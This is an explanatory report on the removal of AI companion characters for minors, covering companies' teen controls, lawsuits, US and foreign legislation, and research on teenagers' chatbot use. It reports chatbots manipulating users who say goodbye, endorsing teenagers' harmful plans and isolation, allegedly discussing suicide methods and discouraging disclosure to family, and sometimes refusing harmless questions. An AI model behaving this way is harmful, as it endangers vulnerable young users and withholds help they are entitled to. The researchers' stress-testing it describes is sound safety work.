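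The episode is relevant to Meta because a company can keep years of children's chats after ending their access to a chatbot, and Meta has not explained what happened to teenagers' old chats with its AI characters.

### OpenAI changes how ChatGPT talks to teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in late September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice, memory and image generation. Parents may also get an alert if OpenAI thinks the teenager is in acute distress. Like Meta's supervision tools, these controls work only if the family links the accounts.

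OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. If the software classifies an adult account as probably belonging to a minor, ChatGPT applies its teenage protections by default. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age.

OpenAI went further on 18 August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17. According to Constantin (2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*), it avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Koh (2026, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*) wrote in The Straits Times that it also aims to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. Bonifacic (2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*) reported that OpenAI tries to enrol every young user automatically.

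OpenAI's rule about feelings governs how the chatbot speaks on any subject, whereas Meta's published limits for its assistant mostly concern particular subjects, such as suicide and romance. A chatbot that never says it missed the user is a poorer companion, even if it will talk at length about the user's day.

Such a rule works only if the model follows it consistently. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and its competitors and found that they applied their limits less strictly as conversations grew longer. ChatGPT for Teens will need the same kind of test. Koh also argues that safeguards like these do little without mandatory age checks. The automatic switch covers registered users whom OpenAI has detected as teenagers, so it depends on software that can make the same mistakes as Meta's.

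### Google, Snap and xAI

None of these three companies is known to have removed its chatbot for all minors. The information below about their controls dates mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have changed some of those controls since.

Google offers Gemini, its general assistant, to teenagers with extra content limits. In 2025 it began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Parents can turn Gemini off in Family Link. That year Google also started testing software in the United States that estimates whether account holders are adults.

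Snap put a chatbot called My AI at the top of Snapchat users' chat lists in 2023. Since early 2024, parents who use Snapchat's Family Center have been able to stop My AI from replying to their teenager. At the end of 2026, Meta still didn't give parents this control over its assistant.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. The Grok app has a Kids Mode, but an optional mode protects a teenager only if somebody turns it on and the teenager leaves it on.

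| Company | Change for minors | How it identifies them | What parents can do | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI characters off for all minors, announced January 2026; assistant stays | Stated birthday and age prediction | See topics and get self-harm alerts; no off switch for the assistant | No sign of new characters for teenagers |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat off since November 2025; Stories and videos stay | Its own tools and outside ones | See reports on activity and time spent | Bankrupt; sale excludes minors' accounts (December 2026) |
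| OpenAI | ChatGPT stays, without romance or implied feelings, since August 2026 | Stated age and age prediction | Set hours, turn off some features, get distress alerts | ChatGPT for Teens in use |
| Google | Gemini stays, with content limits | Account birthday; age estimates in the United States | Turn Gemini off for children under 13 | Seeking exemptions from state laws (September 2026) |
| Snap | My AI stays | Stated birthday | Stop My AI from replying | No general ban known |
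| xAI | Grok stays, with an optional Kids Mode | Mainly stated age | Turn on Kids Mode | No general ban known |

Of the companies covered here, only Character.AI did something close to what Meta did. But Character.AI had no general assistant, so teenagers who lost access to its characters had to leave the app to find another chatbot, while those on Instagram could still use Meta's assistant in the search bar.

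### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Meta paused teenagers' access shortly before trials about social media, whereas the lawsuits against Character.AI were about chatbots. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed the first prominent one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14. Garcia alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. She also sued Google, which had made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders.

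On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, eWeek reports. It banned minors from open-ended chat entirely a year later, after more families had sued. One was the family of Juliana Peralta, a girl from Colorado. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that she started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

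In May 2025 Anne Conway, the judge in Garcia's case, let most of it proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but Conway wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also let Garcia sue over the app as an allegedly defective product, as people do over dangerous cars or toys.

Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to court filings from 7 January 2026 reported by Dawn (2026). The terms were secret. The settlements spared the families a jury trial but left the main questions undecided, including whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death and whether a company can be liable for it.

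In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, brought a similar lawsuit against OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It announced its parental controls a week after the lawsuit. ChatGPT had no companion persona in that case, which suggests that removing AI characters may not be enough to protect minors.

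### Attorneys general, Texas and the FTC

At first, officials had fewer powers than the families' lawyers. On 25 August 2025, soon after Reuters revealed Meta's rules on romantic chats with children, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies. They singled out Meta's rules and warned that they would hold companies accountable for decisions that harmed children. The letter had no legal force of its own, but it made it hard for the companies to claim later that nobody had warned them of the danger.

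A week earlier, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had opened an investigation of Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI. He suspected them of misleading children by presenting chatbots as sources of mental health care. Because the investigation concerned deceptive marketing, Paxton could pursue it under existing consumer law. It is unclear whether the separate agreement Texas reached with Meta in August 2026 settled the matter.

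The Federal Trade Commission followed on 11 September 2025 by ordering seven companies to provide information: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to the FTC, it asked how the companies test the safety of companion chatbots, limit children's use of them, enforce their own age limits and handle personal information from conversations. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders.

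These orders, known as 6(b) orders, let the commission study an industry without accusing anybody of breaking the law. Companies must answer them, but the usual result is a report. The chatbot report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, said it had chosen few companies because it "didn't want this thing to last forever". He worried that the industry would change before the report came out.

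Of the companies that received orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Character.AI has since banned teenagers from open-ended chat and gone bankrupt, Meta has paused its characters, and OpenAI has released a separate version for teenagers. By early December 2026, the FTC had apparently still not published its findings. Its newer investigation, described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, is separate and broader.

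### California signs one bill and vetoes another

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 243 on the day the FTC announced its orders. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described it as the first state law to require specific safety protocols from companies that run companion chatbots.

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some characters in video games. A company that runs a companion chatbot must:

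- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to do something sexual
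- report to the state each year, from July 2027, on how often it referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

These duties are fairly mild. A fourteen-year-old in California can still spend every evening with a companion chatbot, as long as it periodically reminds them that it is a machine. The special rules for minors also apply only when the company knows the user's age. On its own, that condition could give companies a reason not to check, although a company that runs age prediction software on its users would find it harder to claim ignorance.

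Assembly Bill 1064 was much stricter than SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and putting flattery ahead of the facts. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He supported its aim but feared that its broad restrictions could unintentionally amount to a ban on minors using conversational AI.

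His reading was plausible. Every large language model occasionally produces a reply its developer tried to prevent, so it is hard to see how a company could promise that its chatbot isn't foreseeably capable of one. But even without a law, the outcome he wanted to avoid soon happened for companion characters. Character.AI announced its ban sixteen days after the veto, and Meta announced its pause within four months.

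### The GUARD Act and its rivals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, announced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill is the closest legislative equivalent to Meta's pause. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors nationwide, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). It would also require chatbots to disclose to all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

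Under the bill, companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others. K-12 Dive, an education news site, puts the maximum penalty at $100,000 per offence. It also reports that all AI chatbot users, including adults, would have to verify their age. Companies would have 180 days to prepare after the bill became law, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

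The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June, and there is no sign that it has since become law.

Other senators preferred to regulate the chatbots. In June 2026, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a national framework for safety, privacy and parental control. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill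 to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). That second rule resembles New Mexico's order but would apply to every company.

The House of Representatives passed a package of online safety measures for children by a large majority on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

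### Other states and countries

States moved faster. MLex (2026) reported that by June 2026 at least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, including California, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. Republicans and Democrats were choosing conflicting ways to enforce such laws.

New York's legislature went furthest, passing Senate Bill 9051 in June. The bill would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. The title of Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) is premature, because the bill still needs the governor's signature. A milder New York law, in force since November 2025, already requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human.

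McQue found that Google has been helping to write state chatbot laws while pushing for wording that would exempt some of its key products. The obvious place for such an exemption is the definition of a companion chatbot. A definition limited to apps sold as companions would cover Character.AI but not Google's Gemini. It would probably also leave out Meta's assistant, which teenagers kept access to.

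Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbot services to use age assurance to keep sexual material and content about self-harm from children. Chinese regulators published draft rules in December 2025 that were closer to Meta's October plan for parents. A minor would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and the guardian could see a summary of the minor's use, block particular characters and set time limits.

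| Measure | Approach | Who can enforce it | Maximum or minimum sum | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Standards | People harmed by a violation | At least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1064, California | Ban unless the chatbot is safe | Never took effect | None | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| S 9051, New York | Ban | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Passed the legislature in June 2026 |
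| GUARD Act, federal | Ban, with age checks for all | Criminal and civil authorities | Up to $100,000 per offence | Through committee in April 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act, federal | Standards | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Introduced in June 2026 |

### Ban companions or set standards for them

Supporters of a ban can use Character.AI's reasoning. A lonely thirteen-year-old can be harmed by relying on a chatbot that is always available and needs nothing in return, even if a filter catches every forbidden sentence. Their case is stronger because safety limits weaken in long conversations, which are what companion chatbots are meant for.

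A ban is also easier to check than a standard, because anyone with a teenager's account can find out in a minute whether a character opens. Checking a standard would take the same repeated testing as New Mexico's order.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, opposes a ban. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), it argues that the bill violates free speech, imposes intrusive age checks and takes the decision away from parents. It also says companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or even therapists. According to IAPP, Hawley answers that companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure, and he calls the bill "very modest".

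Who is right depends largely on how the bill defines AI companions. ITIF describes them as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. A good tutor does some of that, as does an assistant that responds decently to a teenager in distress. A broad definition could push companies back towards "Sorry, I can't help", the reply that Common Sense Media criticised, while a narrow one would leave out the general assistants that many teenagers already confide in. Civil liberties and privacy groups also consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

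*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) presents ITIF's alternative, a mix of transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that companies would struggle to follow. The parental controls are the weak part of the proposal because they have the same enrolment problem as Meta's supervision.

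Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a legal duty of care instead of voluntary commitments. A company with this duty must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and can be liable if it doesn't. Lawmakers would not have to define a companion precisely, because the duty would also cover an assistant that behaves like one. But it may take years of lawsuits to establish what counts as reasonable, and the most important ones so far have ended in secret settlements.

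Courts may decide on free speech grounds whether companion chatbots can be banned for minors before Congress acts. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, holding that minors have First Amendment rights and that a state can't restrict ideas merely because it thinks them unsuitable. Opponents of a companion ban would rely heavily on that case, because a sympathetic chatbot is less obviously harmful than a game about killing people. But in 2025 the court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, even though the checks burden adults. Rules against sexual chats with minors therefore look much more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on all companion chatbots for minors.

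Both cases concerned works made by people. If courts share Judge Conway's doubt about whether a chatbot's output is speech, legislators will have more freedom to regulate chatbots than the video game case suggests, though users' right to receive information could still limit them. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it did not prevent Meta from pausing access to its own product.

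## What is known about companion chatbots and teenagers

Restrictions on companion chatbots rest on the assumption that teenagers are better off without them. The most direct test would compare teenagers who lost access to their AI characters with similar teenagers who kept it. Researchers have mostly done easier studies, in which they asked teenagers how they use chatbots, compared heavy users with light ones, or posed as teenagers in distress to see how chatbots reply.

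### How many teenagers use companions

The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey also found that 52% used one at least a few times a month.

The survey defined companions broadly, covering "digital friends or characters" on apps such as Character.AI and Replika, but also ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions. Education Week (2025) reported that the result was so high that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though Robb thought many would still be using companions. About a third of the sample also came from a panel that wasn't randomly selected, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

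In the same survey, only 33% of teenagers used companions for social interaction or relationships, including 18% who practised conversation, 9% who had a chatbot as a friend or best friend, and 8% who used one for romance or flirting.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked about specific uses instead. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of 1,458 American teenagers used chatbots, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann also found 12% for emotional or mental health support, so the two surveys' results differ much less than their headline numbers suggest.

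Three newer surveys cover wider age ranges, and two of them include adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). The third survey, of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 (The Washington Times, 2026), asked about seeking help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of those who did so had told nobody.

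The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, reported the highest figures. It surveyed about 5,500 students and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or support (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). But the students all came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity (The Jed Foundation, *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*), and these schools may differ from others.

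| Survey | Ages | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| HealthDay, on a survey of November 2025 | 12–21 | Help from a chatbot with bad moods or stress | 19% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussed feelings or problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
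| Gault, on Gallup's 2026 survey | 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

None of these figures is for Meta's AI characters. About 20% of teenage chatbot users use Meta AI, according to eMarketer's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*, which cites Pew. When Common Sense Media asked young AI users in March 2026 which AI they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT and only 2% named an AI on social media, such as Meta's, Snapchat's or Grok. Some respondents may already have lost access to Meta's characters by then, but the pause probably had little effect on most teenagers and mattered mainly to a small group who had grown attached to a character.

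### Loneliness and well-being

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of young people who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for those who never used AI. But the survey counted search summaries and homework tools as AI, so these figures are weak evidence about companion chatbots.

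Gault reports a similar pattern among people who used AI as a friend, and the Jed Foundation found that students who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts. In all three surveys, the researchers warn that they can't tell whether the AI use or the problems came first. Teenagers who are already lonely have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then worsen their mental health. A meta-analysis of 21 papers found that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

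Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy chatbot users at the first survey tended to remain heavy users. Heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The effect was small. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average (noticeably but not extremely high) scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through reduced contact with people. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be about 0.3 points.

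The study also can't establish that chatbots displaced friends. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the second survey, alongside the well-being and chatbot use they were relating it to. Someone might have turned to Character.AI because they had just lost touch with friends. Almost two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out. The analysis pools users of all ages, so an effect on fourteen-year-olds could be larger or smaller than the average across all users.

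However, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found, in a large study of Japanese adults, that people who used AI companions reported higher well-being, and that the link was strongest among the loneliest. This is also only a correlation, and lonely adults have usually had more practice at friendship than lonely teenagers.

Randomised trials can avoid the question of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because researchers decide who uses the chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, describes a trial lasting several weeks in which heavy or emotionally expressive use went with more loneliness and reliance, while other patterns of use went with short-term relief. But unless the researchers also randomly assigned how much people chatted, lonelier participants may have chosen to chat more, so the result would not show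 which came first.

### Dependence

One in five young AI users told Common Sense Media that going without AI for a month would be somewhat or very hard, as did 42% of daily users. Some of this is clearly about homework, since 16% of those who used AI for schoolwork had trouble starting or finishing it without help. Needing ChatGPT to write an essay is a different problem from being unable to sleep without saying goodnight to a character, but *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers' questionnaires often mix the two.

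At least one experiment has tested a real companion app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

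That result counts against the idea that everyone who tries a companion chatbot gets hooked. It is weaker evidence about the people of most concern, who seek out a companion themselves and talk to it for months. An average across 183 people could hide effects on a few such users. The trial also wasn't designed around teenagers.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that an audit of six large companion apps found five tried to manipulate users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. People from the general population stayed longer in response to these tactics. A regulator could ban the tactics without banning companion apps.

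### How chatbots answer a teenager in distress

The evidence against companions is much stronger on how they respond to teenagers in crisis. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. A researcher played three teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one who used drugs, and had one conversation in each role with every chatbot. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

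| Share of conversations in which the chatbot… | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Replied in a clinically appropriate way | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |
| Got the top rating for empathy | 93% | 42% |

The last row is surprising because companions are supposed to offer empathy. The gaps are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 75 conversations, but the tests took place in the first half of 2025, and companies have changed their products since.

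In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers and pressed ten chatbots to approve six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a teacher. ChatGPT and Gemini each approved one of the six. Of the two companion apps, Replika approved three and Nomi approved five. Overall, the chatbots approved the ideas in about a third of cases (Clark's text gives 19 of 60, while the tables add up to 20).

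Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. The nine included at least one of the two big general assistants, so an assistant can apparently encourage isolation even if it isn't a companion chatbot.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, also finds that companions do worse than general assistants. It covers more studies, though Clark's is one of them. The assistants still miss hints that emerge gradually, as they did in Common Sense Media's November 2025 tests, and they can also refuse harmless questions about suicide. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, a counselling service that might compete with chatbots for teenagers, but their main criticisms apply to the research as much as to the products.

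One criticism is that the testers are adults guessing how teenagers talk. Another is that a reply the testers consider good may not help much. In one study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none had called the crisis line that the chatbot recommended, and some found the referral distressing. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots affected their suicide risk or their likelihood of seeking help.

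These tests partly support Meta's decision to remove the characters and keep the assistant. If a teenager is going to confide in a chatbot, a typical general assistant is the safer choice. But Meta's assistant may not be typical, given how badly Meta's chatbots did in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests. Brewster and colleagues report their results by type of chatbot, so the results don't show how Meta's would have compared.

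It is also unclear how much of the gap between companion apps and general assistants comes from the personas. Most companion apps belong to smaller companies, which may have weaker models or fewer safety staff than OpenAI or Google. Meta's characters and its assistant were much more alike. Of Clark's two Character.AI therapists, one approved one bad idea and the other approved three, which suggests that the persona matters, but each scenario was tested in only one conversation. Running the same scenarios on Meta's assistant and several of its characters would have tested this directly, and Meta could still do so with the characters that adults use.

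### Where teenagers go instead

A teenager who loses access to an AI character can stop using companion chatbots, move to another app, ask a general assistant to play the character, or claim to be an adult. None of these surveys and trials includes data on which option teenagers chose after Character.AI's ban or Meta's pause.

The alternatives were easy to find. Of the 25 chatbots that Brewster and colleagues examined, 11 didn't require users to sign in, and only nine checked age, even counting those that just asked for a date of birth. In Clark's tests, four chatbots asked users to confirm that they were at least 18 and then counselled someone who claimed to be 14, 15 or 16. Many teenagers already had ChatGPT, so they could have switched without downloading anything.

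Existing surveys don't show how losing access to companion chatbots affects teenagers. The share of young Americans asking chatbots for help with their moods rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year, according to HealthDay, but the second survey took place in November 2025, before Meta's pause and just as Character.AI's ban was starting. Common Sense Media's 2025 and 2026 surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so comparing them wouldn't help either. Zhang and colleagues collected answers until May 2026, and 108 of their 439 returning users had stopped using Character.AI, but the results don't distinguish people who left by choice from any who lost access.

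How well a ban protects teenagers depends heavily on where they go instead. Suppose 100 teenagers in a crisis would each have confided in a companion chatbot. At the rates in the 25-chatbot study, 22 would get an appropriate reply. If they all switched to general assistants, 83 would. If half switched to general assistants and half to another companion app, about 53 would. These rates come from simulated conversations and aren't Meta's, and the example leaves out teenagers who would stop using chatbots and tell a parent, or nobody.

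Meta knows which teenagers used the characters before the cut-off, and could count from its own records how many then tried to change their listed birthday, opened a second account or began asking the assistant to role-play. It can't see what they did on other companies' apps, so somebody would have to ask them.

The age limit gives researchers a decent way to test how the characters affect mood. Users just under 18 lost the characters, but they are otherwise much like users just over 18, who kept them. If the younger group became less lonely than the older group, the pause would be a plausible reason. Researchers would need Meta's help to find enough of these users, because few people in a general survey would have used the characters regularly. The result would apply best to older teenagers, and a thirteen-year-old might react quite differently.

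### The cases for access and for removal

People who favour access argue that a chatbot is a safe place to practise social skills. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a report on young people's well-being, lists rehearsing difficult conversations among the ways teenagers use chatbots. In the survey by Robb and Mann, 39% of companion users said they had practised a social skill with a companion and then used it in real life, most often starting a conversation. Girls reported this more often than boys. Lonely children are more likely than others to use AI for practice, so chatbots seem to reach some of those who need it.

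Practising conversations with a companion chatbot could plausibly help teenagers, but the only evidence is what they say about themselves. A boy who practised asking someone to a dance, and then asked, might have done so anyway. Still, Robb and Mann recommend that companies support conversation practice for social anxiety, even though they want under-18s kept off today's companions.

The other argument for access concerns teenagers who have nobody else. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health surveyed over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, so some were adults. Twelve percent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% reported turning to it because they had no one they trusted to talk to. Many felt better for a while, but The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that the relief didn't reliably last and that experiences were worse when AI replaced other care.

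Taking away a chatbot that somebody in that position confides in could do real harm. But most of these young people used tools that weren't built for mental health support, many of which the foundation describes as general-purpose. An AI assistant can also role-play the other person in an awkward conversation, so neither argument for access clearly requires bringing the characters back.

Common Sense Media says in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) that "AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18". Robb and Mann think the potential for serious harm will outweigh the benefits until companies check ages properly and redesign their products to avoid emotional dependency. They add that with so many users, even a low rate of harm would affect a large number of teenagers.

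Poor crisis responses are the best-supported part of this case, since independent testers have found them repeatedly in companion products. Tests, including those of Meta's own characters, also give good support to the worry about sexual content. Surveys give only a rough idea of how many teenagers come across it. About a third of companion users told Robb and Mann that a companion had made them uncomfortable at least once. In 2026, 17% of young chatbot users told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had said or shown something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

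Much less evidence supports the claim that companion chatbots replace friends. Among the companion users in the 2025 survey, 80% spent more time with friends than with the chatbots, and only 6% did the reverse. That 6% is still about 4% of all American teenagers, and they could be in serious trouble without affecting the averages much.

Character.AI's concern about open-ended chat itself may be right, but the evidence so far is mostly about bad replies, which a company can try to fix.
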